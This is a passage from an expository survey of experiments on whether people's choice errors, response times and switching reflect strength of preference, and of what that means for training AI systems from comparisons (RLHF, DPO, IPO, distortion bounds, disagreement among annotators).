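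Response times performed poorly with real annotators. In MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot answers, 227 crowdworkers judged answers to 5,323 prompts. Kaufmann and colleagues compared times only between judgments by the same worker on texts of similar length, but the times still performed worse than the workers' own labels of "slight" and "clear" preference. A likely reason is that the workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times covered much more than the choice.

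### Reading, fatigue and habit

Even with a simpler task, reading would take up most of the time people spend comparing chatbot answers. Suppose Tom needs one second to decide on one pair and half a second on another, and reads four words a second. Ten extra words in the second pair add 2.5 seconds, five times the difference the researcher wants to measure. Grouping texts by length helps. The researcher could also show both answers first and start timing when the buttons appear, but Tom may already have decided while reading.

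People also differ in their usual speed. Anne may have answered before Bob because she is younger or relies on a rule of thumb. Jiang and colleagues therefore estimate each person's baseline speed and how strongly their response times vary with gaps in value between options. They tested this on 30 people choosing mobile phone contracts, using an eye tracker to record how long each person looked at each attribute. Models that combined choices, response times and attention matched people's preferences better than models that left some of this information out. Li and colleagues suggest that eye tracking could also identify answers given while distracted.

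Speed can also change within a session. If Tom gets bored and halves the evidence he needs, he decides in about half the time, and an observer who assumes he is as careful as before will infer a gap in value twice as large. If fatigue slows him down instead, his preferences will look weaker. Asking questions in random order keeps these changes from systematically affecting some pairs more than others, and a researcher can also limit comparisons to answers from the same part of a session.

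Habit and expertise are harder to correct for. A pharmacist who sees prescriptions every day may recognise a dangerous dose instantly, and a copy editor may spot a misspelling just as fast, even though much less is at stake. Psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model for tasks such as judging which way dots are moving, where the drift rate reflects how clear the difference is. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that people can choose quickly when one option is obviously but only slightly better, as with a 15% chance of £16 and a 15% chance of £15. Response times can be used even when people make few errors, but like errors, they may measure how easy a difference is to see rather than how much it matters to the chooser.

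Comparing times only within one kind of question reduces this problem, because spelling mistakes are probably about equally easy to spot. But a researcher who never compares spelling pairs with medical pairs can't use the times to find out how much more the medical advice matters.

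## Whether people's choice errors track differences in value

Noisy-choice models assume that people err more often when two options are closer in value, and the simulated teachers were built to do so. Finding out whether real people do the same requires experiments.

Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee ran an early experiment in 1951, in which people gambled at poker dice. For some players, the share of bets accepted rose with the utility of the bet in an S-shaped curve, much like the logit curve. But they had worked out each player's utilities from bets the player was indifferent about, so the curve had to pass through 50% at a utility gap of zero. They also chose which players' curves to publish, and did not present the curves as a test.

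### Why a good fit is not a test

Fitting a logit or probit model raises the same problem less obviously, because fitting favors utilities that make errors rarer as the gaps between them grow. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite earlier work in which two of them avoided the problem by estimating each person's utilities from one part of the data and counting errors in the rest.

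A simulation shows why the split matters. The two researchers simulated 93 people who each made 170 random choices about whether to accept a bet, and fitted a random-utility model to all the choices. When they plotted the same choices against the fitted utilities, they got a smooth S-shaped curve, as if the random choices expressed preferences. For example, a simulated person who happened to accept many long shots would have looked fond of risk, so the model would have assigned that person a high utility for long shots. When the researchers fitted the model to half of the choices and plotted the other half, the curve disappeared.

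### Betting on cards

They then applied the method to 96 students, but excluded three for not understanding the task. In each of 170 rounds, a student saw a red card, two black cards and a prize, and could pay 10 cents to bet that the next black card would beat the red one. Suppose the red card is an 8 and the black cards are a 2 and a 4. Eight black cards remain, and only the 9 and the 10 win, so the chance of winning is one in four. A prize of 40 cents would make the bet fair. If the prize is 24 cents, most people should pass, but someone who likes risk enough might reasonably bet.

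The researchers estimated each student's attitude to risk from the odd-numbered rounds and used it to judge choices in the even-numbered ones, and vice versa. They counted a choice as an error if it went against the estimated utilities. On average, students erred in 27% of rounds, with individual rates ranging from 10% to 44%. Students erred about half the time when the estimated utility gap between betting and passing was close to zero, and the error rate fell gradually to almost zero as the gap became very large. Other utility functions and another model of the noise gave similar results.

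Differences in expected utility predicted errors better than differences in average payout, which ignore attitudes to risk. A 1% larger gap in expected utility raised the chance of a correct choice by 0.18%, compared with 0.12% for a 1% larger gap in average payout. Students also took longer to decide when the expected utilities were close, but not when the average payouts were.

The card game also tested another explanation for errors, that people perceive numbers imprecisely. People are slower and less accurate at picking the larger number from 5 and 6 than from 2 and 9. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) argue that this kind of imprecision can explain noisy choices between gambles. If so, error rates might measure how similar two amounts look. If the imprecision grows in proportion to the amounts, people would confuse £100 with £120 as often as £10 with £12, although the first difference is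 ten times as large.

In the experiment by Khaw, Li and Woodford, larger numbers always meant larger payoffs, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of their value. The card game can. If the red card is an 8, for example, the odds are the same whether one of the black cards already drawn was a 4 or a 7. After the researchers accounted for the gap in utility, the distance between the cards had no significant effect on errors, though students were slightly slower when the cards were close. Confusion over irrelevant numbers therefore explains little. But students may still have misjudged the prize or the chance of winning, and that imprecision could cause the errors near indifference.

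The card game has its own weakness, because a choice counts as an error when it goes against estimated utilities. A student who never errs but likes risk slightly more than estimated will accept some bets that she should narrowly refuse according to the model, and these will count as errors. These apparent errors all lie near the estimated indifference point, so even a group of perfectly consistent students could produce a gradual curve. To rule this out, an experimenter has to offer the same person the same pair several times, because switching can be observed without estimating utility.

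### The claim that people randomise on purpose

When experimenters repeat a question, nearly everyone changes their answer at some point, but some economists doubt that these switches are errors. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between lotteries. In one pair, the options were an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a lottery that paid between 32 and 56 tokens, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. Ten pairs came up three times each, scattered among other questions, and 90% of the students switched at least once.

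The experimenters then told the students that they would ask seven of the pairs three times in a row, and did so. 71% still switched. It seems unlikely that their mood or information changed between identical questions asked moments apart. In a questionnaire, 79% of those who switched said they did so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. In shorter follow-ups, half of the participants switched on a lottery question with stakes ten times as high, 34% on a choice between payments at different dates, and 42% on a choice about dividing money among participants.

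Switching can make sense because the experimenters pay for only one randomly selected answer. Someone who picks A in half of the repeats and B in the other half in effect gets a coin flip between them. Agranov and Ortoleva discuss one theory of why a person might want that, which assumes that people evaluate a lottery with several utility functions and use only the lowest valuation.

Suppose lottery A is worth $10 by one function and $5 by another, while B is worth $4 by the first and $10 by the second. Each lottery counts as the lower of its two values, so A counts as $5 and B as $4. If a mixture is worth roughly the average of its parts, choosing A 55% of the time and B otherwise is worth about $7 by both functions, so it counts as more than either lottery alone.

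Choice frequency would then no longer track strength of preference. Doubling all four amounts would double the gap between A and B, but the best mixture would still be to choose A 55% of the time, so an analyst using the logit formula would infer the same small gap in both cases.

Agranov and Ortoleva also found that differences in expected utility did little to explain switching once their regressions controlled for whether each pair was labeled "easy" or "hard". They interpret the results as evidence that most switching is deliberate, but acknowledge that they could not rule out a random-utility model with a new random disturbance for each answer, even when the person knows that consecutive questions are identical.

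### Repeating choices across a range of gaps

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed these data and attributed the result to how the pairs were chosen. The average payouts of the two lotteries differ by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and by 15 to 60 tokens in the easy pairs, and no pair falls in between. Agranov and Ortoleva had selected the hard pairs from a pilot study because people split about evenly on them and decided slowly. Strength of preference predicts the same behaviour when options are close in value. The hard or easy label therefore largely overlaps with the difference in average payouts, and a regression that includes both cannot separate their effects.

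To fill the gap in the middle, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 103 students in Zurich seven of the original pairs and 30 new ones. Each of these pairs appeared four times, scattered among the others. The researchers used another 20 pairs, shown once each, to estimate the students' utilities.

| Pairs | Difference in average payout (points) | Cases in which a student switched |
|---|---|---|
| Four "hard" pairs | 0 to 7.25 | 50.5% |
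| Thirty new pairs | 1 to 45 | 16.2% |
| Two "easy" pairs | 15 and 50.5 | 1.5% |
| A sure 103 against a sure 98 | 5 | 3.9% |

Students chose more consistently between options with a larger average gap in estimated utility, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across the 37 pairs. The inconsistency was visible in their choices, so poor estimates of their utilities cannot have created it. This is the best evidence that real inconsistency occurs mostly when people are nearly indifferent between the options.

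The same students could later randomise openly. For each pair of lotteries, they chose one of five urns. Each urn held four balls, and each ball stood for one of the two lotteries. A student who wanted lottery A three-quarters of the time could pick an urn with three balls for A. If such students had been switching on purpose, they should have chosen A in three of the four earlier repeats.

Students picked a mixed urn 945 times, and the urn's proportions matched their earlier choices in only 15% of those cases. Someone who chose independently each time, with the desired probabilities, would often miss an exact match by chance but would still match about 40% of the time. In 61% of the cases, the student had chosen the same lottery in all four repeats. In nearly half of the cases where a student had switched, that student declined to mix when offered the urns.

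Most of the switching in this experiment was probably not an attempt to produce a mixture the student wanted. Students may have been unable to plan the right proportions because they did not know how often each pair would come back. That might explain choosing A twice instead of three times, but it is a weaker explanation for never switching.

### Who chooses a coin flip

In two online experiments, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues studied when people openly choose to randomise. They showed 225 people the 37 pairs twice, once as before and once with every payoff halved, and offered a free coin flip as a third option. Halving the payoffs shrinks the gap in value, so people who flip because they are nearly indifferent should flip more often. But in the example with two utility functions, halving the payoffs would leave the best mixture unchanged.

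People chose the coin in 4.7% of decisions with full payoffs and 5.5% with halved ones. The difference is statistically significant but small, and another possible explanation is that people flipped the coin to save effort because lower payoffs made thinking less worthwhile. With halved payoffs, people also flipped the coin more often on easy pairs (8.7% of decisions) than on hard ones (6.2%), which fits badly with strength of preference because the gaps in the easy pairs were still much larger.

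In the other experiment, 221 people saw the seven original pairs four times without a coin and four times with one. They chose the coin 11.9% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time, on average, when it cost 10p, 30p or 50p. Fifty-six people, about a quarter, paid for it at least once. That is close to the 29% who did so when Agranov and Ortoleva charged 5 cents, so the two sides agree fairly well on how many people will occasionally pay to randomise.

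Researchers disagree about how much ordinary switching comes from deliberate randomising. Low demand for a paid coin does not settle the question because, as Agranov and Ortoleva point out, people may be able to randomise without one. How often someone flipped the coin was almost unrelated to how often they switched without it (rank correlation 0.07), which is stronger evidence against a large role for deliberate randomising. But the coin allowed only a 50–50 mixture, and in this experiment the gap in utility did not significantly predict coin flips either.

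Participants also explained their choices differently from those in Los Angeles. About 90% had noticed that pairs were repeated, and 84% of these said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who said they had not tried, ten mentioned hedging or something like it and twelve said they had changed their minds. Announcing the repeats, which doesn't happen with most real choices, may account for much of the difference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that switching in announced repeats is convincing evidence that people want to randomise, but suggest that the announcement itself may have prompted them to vary their answers.

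### Replies from the other side

Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) survey evidence that people want to randomise in games and in choices about risk, time and sharing. People who randomise in one of these domains tend to do so in others. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues respond to a similar finding by arguing that some people may simply be noisier than others, or closer to indifference, whatever they are choosing.

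Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Applicants to German medical schools must submit several rankings of universities at the same time, and economists found that 14% submitted rankings that contradicted one another. Because applicants submit the rankings together, a change of mood is unlikely to explain the contradictions.

The newest defence is by Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*. They gave 109 students in Rome the same ten pairs of lotteries repeatedly, first scattered and then in announced repeats. When neither lottery was plainly better, students departed from their first answer in more than a third of the scattered decisions. In the announced repeats, they still did so in 20% of decisions on easy pairs and 27% on hard ones.

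Manghi and colleagues attribute the switching to conflicts between the lotteries' most noticeable features. For example, one lottery may offer a better chance of the top prize but also a greater risk of winning nothing. They suggest that people mostly take the safer lottery and occasionally try for the top prize, and they say the gap in average payout does not matter.

Their figures give only mixed support for that last claim. The gap had no significant effect on switching in their first regression, but in both regressions that took conflict into account, switching fell significantly as the gap grew. The experiment was also poorly suited to finding an effect, because the average payouts in these pairs differed by no more than 5 units, and most by less than 3.

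The two accounts overlap. In Manghi and colleagues' formal model, people weigh the conflicting features against one another and mix their choices when the overall margin is small. Conflict may then be one reason two options are close in value. People would switch most often near indifference, whether deliberately or by mistake. The difference between deliberate and mistaken switching matters when an analyst infers value gaps from choice frequencies, because people who mix on purpose can change the proportions to suit how the experimenter pays them.

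### How closely error rates follow the size of a gap

Conflict helps to explain the last row of the table, which the logit model cannot. A sure 103 points is only 5 points better than a sure 98, a smaller difference than in three of the four hard pairs. Yet just 4 of the 103 students ever switched, compared with about half on a typical hard pair. In an even more extreme case from Agranov and Ortoleva, one lottery paid 17 tokens for certain and the other paid 17 or 18 with equal probability. The second was better by only half a token on average, or 2.5 cents, but just 6% of students switched, while 39% did on a hard pair with a difference of 7.25 tokens.

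An analyst who inverted the logit formula would conclude that the half-token improvement mattered more than the larger one. This result illustrates the spelling and medical objection with real data, since people rarely err when one option is obviously better, even if it is only slightly better.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that another type of model avoids this false prediction. It puts the noise in the person's attitude to risk instead of in the value of each lottery, so the person prefers the safer lottery only when they feel cautious enough. No attitude to risk makes 98 points better than 103, so the model predicts no errors on that pair. If the model is right, an error-free record may show only that the person's changing tastes all favour the same option, however small the difference in value.

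Large differences are hard to tell apart, for the reason the theory gives. Students switched in four cases on the pair with a 5-point difference and in only three cases on the two easy pairs combined, which had differences of 15 and 50.5 points. An analyst who saw only these choices could not tell which of the three differences was largest, or by how much.

Between the extremes, errors are only loosely related to the difference in value. The estimated difference in utility accounted for about 5% of the variation in how consistently a particular student chose on a particular pair. The true relationship is probably stronger, because four repeats measure consistency crudely and 20 choices are too few to estimate utilities precisely. But although the effect is clear when averaged over 103 students, it is a poor guide to one student's preference between two options.

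On the seven original pairs alone, the estimated gap accounted for 8% of the variation. Adding labels for the hard pairs and the plainly better option raised this to 25%, while the estimated effect of the gap fell by more than half. Either the estimates of the gaps are inaccurate, or some pairs are hard to choose between for reasons besides the size of the gap.

Experimenters have good evidence that people switch more often near indifference, but they have not shown that error rates measure the size of the gap in value. The logit formula goes further and assigns a gap of a definite size to each choice frequency. Testing it would require many more repeats per pair and a measure of the gaps that does not depend on choice frequencies. The S-shaped curve from the card game is not enough to confirm the formula, because the curve combines people with different amounts of noise, and several noise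 distributions produce a similar shape.

### How common near-error-free choosers are

Few people are consistent about everything. In Zurich, 3 of the 103 students gave the same answer in every repeat of all 37 pairs, and in Los Angeles 5 of 80 never switched. But most people were consistent about most pairs. The Zurich students gave the same answer all four times in 81% of cases, where a case is one student's answers to one pair. So even people who err on some pairs often choose almost deterministically on others.

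Four identical answers are weak evidence that a person rarely errs. Someone who picks the better option 95% of the time will pick it four times in a row 81% of the time. Showing that a person errs less than once in a hundred choices would take about 300 error-free repeats.

Consistency also changes with practice. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, gave 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 sets of two to four lotteries, and showed each set five times. Participants could postpone a choice at a small expected cost rather than answer arbitrarily. In the first round, 34% made choices that fitted a single strict ranking of the lotteries. By the fifth round 57.5% did, without any feedback, and average decision time had fallen from 21 seconds to 8. If practice reduces errors without changing what people want, an analyst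 who assumes a constant β will mistake the improvement for larger gaps in value.

Only 11% of participants kept to one strict ranking through all 75 decisions. Counting switches as indifference raises that share to 26%. Davidson and Marschak had worried that this approach would make indifference all-pervasive, but here it still doesn't explain the choices of about three-quarters of participants.

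Dohmen and Gerasimou also report that people with greater cognitive ability chose more consistently, and that those who became consistent during the session had greater cognitive ability than those who did not. But Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, followed the same people from an experiment into a supermarket and found evidence against a general ability to choose consistently.

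Researchers recruited 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain, who made 22 decisions about how to divide money between two risky accounts. They compared these decisions with two years of the same customers' meat and vegetable purchases. In each setting, they scored how closely a single utility function could explain all of a customer's choices. A score of 1 means that a utility function explains them perfectly, and a score of 0.95 means that the contradictions disappear if the customer may waste 5% of the budget. The average score was 0.94 in the experiment and 0.95 in the supermarket, but customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated.

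Part of the reason may be that the supermarket score is a rough measure. Customers' tastes changed with the seasons, for example, and the score counts these changes as inconsistency. Yet in a second experiment with 302 other customers, those who were consistent about risk also tended to be consistent about sharing money and buying food, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.31. Consistency seems to carry over between similar tasks more than between an experiment and everyday life.

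Customers who shopped on ten more days a month scored 0.024 higher in the supermarket, but not significantly higher in the experiment. They may have learned to shop more consistently with practice, but their monthly totals may also be less erratic because each total combines more purchases. A short intelligence test did not predict the main score in either setting, though it did predict how well people avoided plainly worse options in the experiment.

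Frequent shoppers are the closest to experts in any of these experiments, but their score measures how well their purchases fit together, not whether they repeat the same choice. None of the researchers gave doctors, engineers or other specialists repeated choices in their own field. The specialist with a β of 5 is plausible, since people err less at tasks they know well, but these experiments do not directly estimate how rarely such a person errs. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that someone with a high β for medical questions would not necessarily have a high β for questions about, say, writing style.

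## What missing strength of preference does to AI systems trained on comparisons

A developer who wants a chatbot to give one person the best of three answers only needs to know which answer that person ranks first, not how strongly they prefer it. Strength matters when improving one kind of answer leaves less room to improve another, or when people disagree and the chatbot has to give them all the same answer. Both problems arise in the usual training methods.

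### From comparisons to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to people's comparisons, usually with one label per pair. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as adjusting the model's predicted win rates to match those in the data. The logit formula has no separate β here, so the gap between two rewards represents the product βΔ.

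Developers then train the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is a constant τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the answers have shifted. The best compromise between reward and penalty has a simple form:

new odds of A against B = old odds × exp(reward gap / τ)

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 10% of the time and answer B otherwise, and τ is 1. A reward gap of 2 in favour of A raises its share to 45%, and a gap of 4 raises it to 86%. The size of the gap affects what the model does even when the reward model ranks the answers correctly. If the reward model gives a spelling correction the same gap as a correction to dangerous medical advice, training raises the odds of both corrections by the same factor. The developer can lower τ to make the medical advice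 safer, but that also raises the odds of the spelling correction further.

### Fifty-one people against forty-nine

When people disagree, comparisons can get even the order of the options wrong. Suppose 51 people prefer A by 0.01 and 49 prefer B by 1, and the chatbot must give all of them the same answer. If nobody makes errors, A wins by 51 to 49, even though A is worth only 0.51 more in total to the first group and B is worth 49 more to the second.

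Now suppose everyone has a β of 4. The 51 people barely care, so about 25 of them pick B. Of the 49 who care a lot, 48 pick B. B wins by about 73 to 27, which agrees with the total value.

The next table shows the results for other levels of consistency. The last column gives the average value gap an analyst would infer by treating all the votes as one noisy person's choices with a known β. The true average gap is 0.485 in favour of B.

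| β | Votes for B out of 100 | Inferred average gap in favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 73 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 73 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 63 | 0.005 |
| No errors | 49 | A appears better |

The inferred size goes wrong long before the order does. A doesn't overtake B until β reaches about 390, when even the people with a gap of 0.01 choose A 98% of the time. So the example shows a risk when choosers are extremely consistent, or when a group's preferences are far weaker than the other side's but still consistent.

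It also assumes that everyone has the same β. Suppose all 100 people have a gap of 0.1, but the 51 who prefer A have a β of 0.4 and the 49 who prefer B have a β of 40. The votes are again 73 to 27 for B, although A now has the larger total value (5.1 against 4.9). Noisy voting gives more weight to stronger preferences only if the people who choose more consistently do so because they care more, not because they are more careful.

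Some people would also reject maximising total value, and think 51 votes should beat 49 however strongly anyone feels. In the theory below, the goal is to maximise average value, which requires measuring how much more each person values one option than another on a common scale.

### How much average value training can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss as "distortion". They give each person a value between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that people choose by the logit formula with a common β. Distortion is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, of the best average value any permitted model could achieve to the average value the trained model achieves. A distortion of 5 means the trained model might deliver only a fifth of the best achievable average value.

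When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is close to 1 when β is small and close to β/2 when β is large. Nash learning from human feedback achieves it by looking for a model whose answers no other permitted model's answers would beat on average, instead of fitting rewards. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this formula when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They also prove that RLHF's distortion can be at least about β when β is large. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis, so the same limits apply.

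| β | Errors when the gap is 1 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 5 | 25 |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 10 | 100 |

The guarantees worsen because the logit curve flattens. With a β of 1, a gap of 0.01 moves a person's choices 0.25 percentage points away from an even split, and a gap of 1 moves them 23 points, or 92 times as far. With a β of 10, the same gaps move choices 2.5 and 50 points, so the larger gap has only 20 times the effect despite being 100 times as large.

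The proof that no method can do better uses this difference. Suppose β is 10 and there are many possible answers. About 4.8% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The small group that likes A raises its win rate exactly as much as everyone else lowers it, so A wins half its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another. On average, A is worth five times as much as any other answer, but every comparison splits 50-50, so no method can find A except by luck.

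RLHF can do much worse when the model has to stay close to its starting point. Suppose β is still 10 and a third answer, C, dominates the data. Two people in 10,000 value B at 1 and the other two answers at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. C beats both A and B nearly every time, but B beats C slightly more often than A does because of the two people who prefer it. If C appears more than about 21,000 times as often as A or B, B's extra wins against C outweigh the direct comparisons between A and B, and B gets a higher reward than A. If the starting model almost never produces C and the penalty keeps C rare, training shifts the model towards B, although A is worth 500 times as much on average.

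Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β in cases like this one. The distortion has no limit if the developer chooses the two answers in a pair jointly in an unfavourable way. Nash learning keeps its earlier guarantee.

That example depends on comparing answers that the model hardly ever gives. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, show that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model gives. If the compared answers come from the starting model, RLHF with a cap on rewards has a distortion proportional to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. Developers can avoid the worst result by choosing which answers people compare, but the guarantee still weakens as people become more consistent.

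These are worst cases, and the one test on human ratings found milder distortion. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as their values, simulated one comparison per person, and measured the distortion for whichever of six groups did worst. For Nash learning, it was 1.27 with a β of 4 and 1.28 with error-free choosers, for whom the theory gives no guarantee, so removing the errors hardly mattered. But the study required every policy to stay fairly close to an equal mix of the four coffees, which limits how badly any method could do. The equal mix itself scored 1.12, so training on everyone's comparisons left the worst-off group further behind than no training.

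### Infinite gaps and the weakened penalty

An earlier problem arises even when everyone agrees. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) considers two answers, A and B, where people always prefer A. As with Tom's record, the reward gap that fits best is infinite. With an infinite gap, the formula for the new odds gives a model that never produces B, whatever τ is, so the penalty no longer keeps the model near its starting point.

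Unanimous labels are more common in small samples. If people prefer A 80% of the time, three labels will all favour A about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected than DPO in practice, because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from learning the infinite reward gaps that would best fit unanimous labels. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

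Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds of winning with the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and A always beats B. Under IPO, the trained model gives A with probability 1/(1+exp(−0.5/τ)), which is 51% when τ is 10, 62% when τ is 1 and 99.3% when τ is 0.1. Under DPO, it is 100% at every τ. Azar and colleagues ran small experiments with three possible answers and one label per pair. DPO converged on the winning answer at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed near the starting point when τ was large. DPO also drove the probability of an answer to zero if it had never won a comparison, which is likely to be common with many answers and few labels. They left tests on language models to later work.

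Later papers mostly agree with this diagnosis. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO's implied rewards tend towards infinity and can produce useless models, and proposes training the language model to match an explicit reward model instead. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses IPO because its bounded preferences cannot overwhelm the penalty. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls only the ratio between the two answers in a pair, so both could become unlikely while the model shifts towards a third answer that nobody compared.

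IPO doesn't recover strength of preference either. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that IPO sets the same target gap for every pair, which pushes small gaps up and large ones down. The spelling correction and the medical correction would both get that target. The fixed target prevents an error-free record from producing an excessively large change in the model, but the developer still doesn't know which changes should be large.

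### When disagreement looks like noise

Azar and colleagues define the probability that A beats B as an average over people, and developers usually pool labels the same way. A 73% win rate may therefore show only how many people prefer A, not how strongly, as with the commuters split between bus and car.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them but very valuable to the minority who need it. When trained on all users' pooled comparisons, the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. None of the users makes an error, but a reward model would treat the minority's choices as noise around a common preference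 for leaving the grant out.

The fitted rewards provably rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. This ranking can contradict a majority's preference between two answers. Suppose 60 people rank A first, B second and C third, and 40 rank B first, C second and A third. If the data compare only A and B, A gets the higher reward. If C is included and all pairs are equally common, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B gets the higher reward even though 60 of the 100 people still prefer A to B.

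The Borda count gives a hint of preference strength here, because the 40 people put C between B and A, whereas the 60 put nothing between A and B. But the hint depends on which other answers are in the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that what DPO learns depends on how developers sample the alternatives, even with infinite data. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* adds that developers may collect too many comparisons of, for example, long or controversial answers, and that the result also depends on which annotators judge which pairs.

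Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that rewards learned from pooled comparisons still rank answers by average value if two conditions hold. People's departures from the average must follow the same distribution for every answer, and they must be independent between answers. The result excludes some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant example breaks the first condition, because people differ much more about the grant than about ordinary advice. In general, no algorithm can always recover the order of the averages from such comparisons, however many it gets.

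They also tested pooling on a real dataset, in which some annotators had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 52.4% of the time. The rate was 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. They then trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, and ranked answers by the bottom of that range. This lowered the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. A wide range is a useful warning that people or criteria conflict, but it doesn't establish how much is at stake for either side.

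Recording who gave each label would help more. If 60% of votes go to A because everyone wavers, two independent answers from the same person agree 52% of the time. If people are firmly divided, the two answers always agree. Shirali and colleagues use a second label from the same user to correct DPO approximately for differences between people. With a label from every type of user on every pair, they can design a training method that converges on the model with the highest average reward, but it learns only from the pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that no method of this kind, which trains the language model directly, can use the other pairs. If the users never err, identifying them separates the 51 from the 49 but doesn't show that one group cares a hundred times as much.

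### What a shared reward model can recover

Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time. A real reward model scores answers to every prompt with the same network, so it can apply a tradeoff learned from one prompt to another. If people accept three misspellings to avoid one small factual error in an answer about history, the reward model may weigh spelling and accuracy similarly in an answer about medicine. With enough comparisons that force such tradeoffs, even error-free choices can determine the relative weights of the features, though not their overall scale.

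*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) contains a stronger result for noisy choosers. If the true reward function belongs to a known, finite set of candidates, then with high probability the sum of squared errors in the estimated reward gaps, taken over all the pairs that people compared, stays below a fixed limit however many pairs there are. The average squared error per pair therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of pairs grows. One label per pair is enough, because each label helps to rule out candidates for every prompt.

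The proof requires rewards between 0 and 1, so it assumes that people pick the worse answer at least 27% of the time. If reward gaps could reach 10, the slope of the logit curve at its flattest would fall from 0.20 to 0.00005, and the limit on the error would become too loose to be useful. The theorem is therefore of little use for people who almost always pick the better answer.

When people choose consistently, recovering the strength of their preferences depends on which conflicts the data contain. If medical answers in the dataset never trade safety against style, the reward model will still produce some ratio between the two, but that ratio will come from whatever the network treats as similar. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem describes the extreme case, in which nothing connects the two prompts. Sharing features across prompts also doesn't help with anonymous disagreement, since the same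 51 people might outnumber the same 49 on every prompt.

### When a ranking is enough

Finding the best option for one person doesn't require knowing the strength of their preferences. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes only that a person picks the option they prefer more often than not. Choices between all pairs are then enough to identify the person's preferences and a reward function that represents them, and an error-free person is a special case. The logit model can also closely fit an error-free person because, as Knox and colleagues point out, scaling up the rewards makes its predictions almost error-free. The resulting numbers are arbitrary, but the best option still gets the highest one. The ranking does have to cover the options that the developer will choose between, whether those are single answers, whole chatbots or gambles.

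A ranking is also enough when everyone shares a favourite answer, or when the system can give different people different answers. A chatbot that recognised its users could give A to the 51 and B to the 49 without having to weigh one group's feelings against the other's. Brodkey and colleagues tried a partial version of this on the coffee ratings, using overlapping groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. With error-free choosers, distortion in the worst group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everybody got the same mix. The problem remains where people within a group disagree about coffee.
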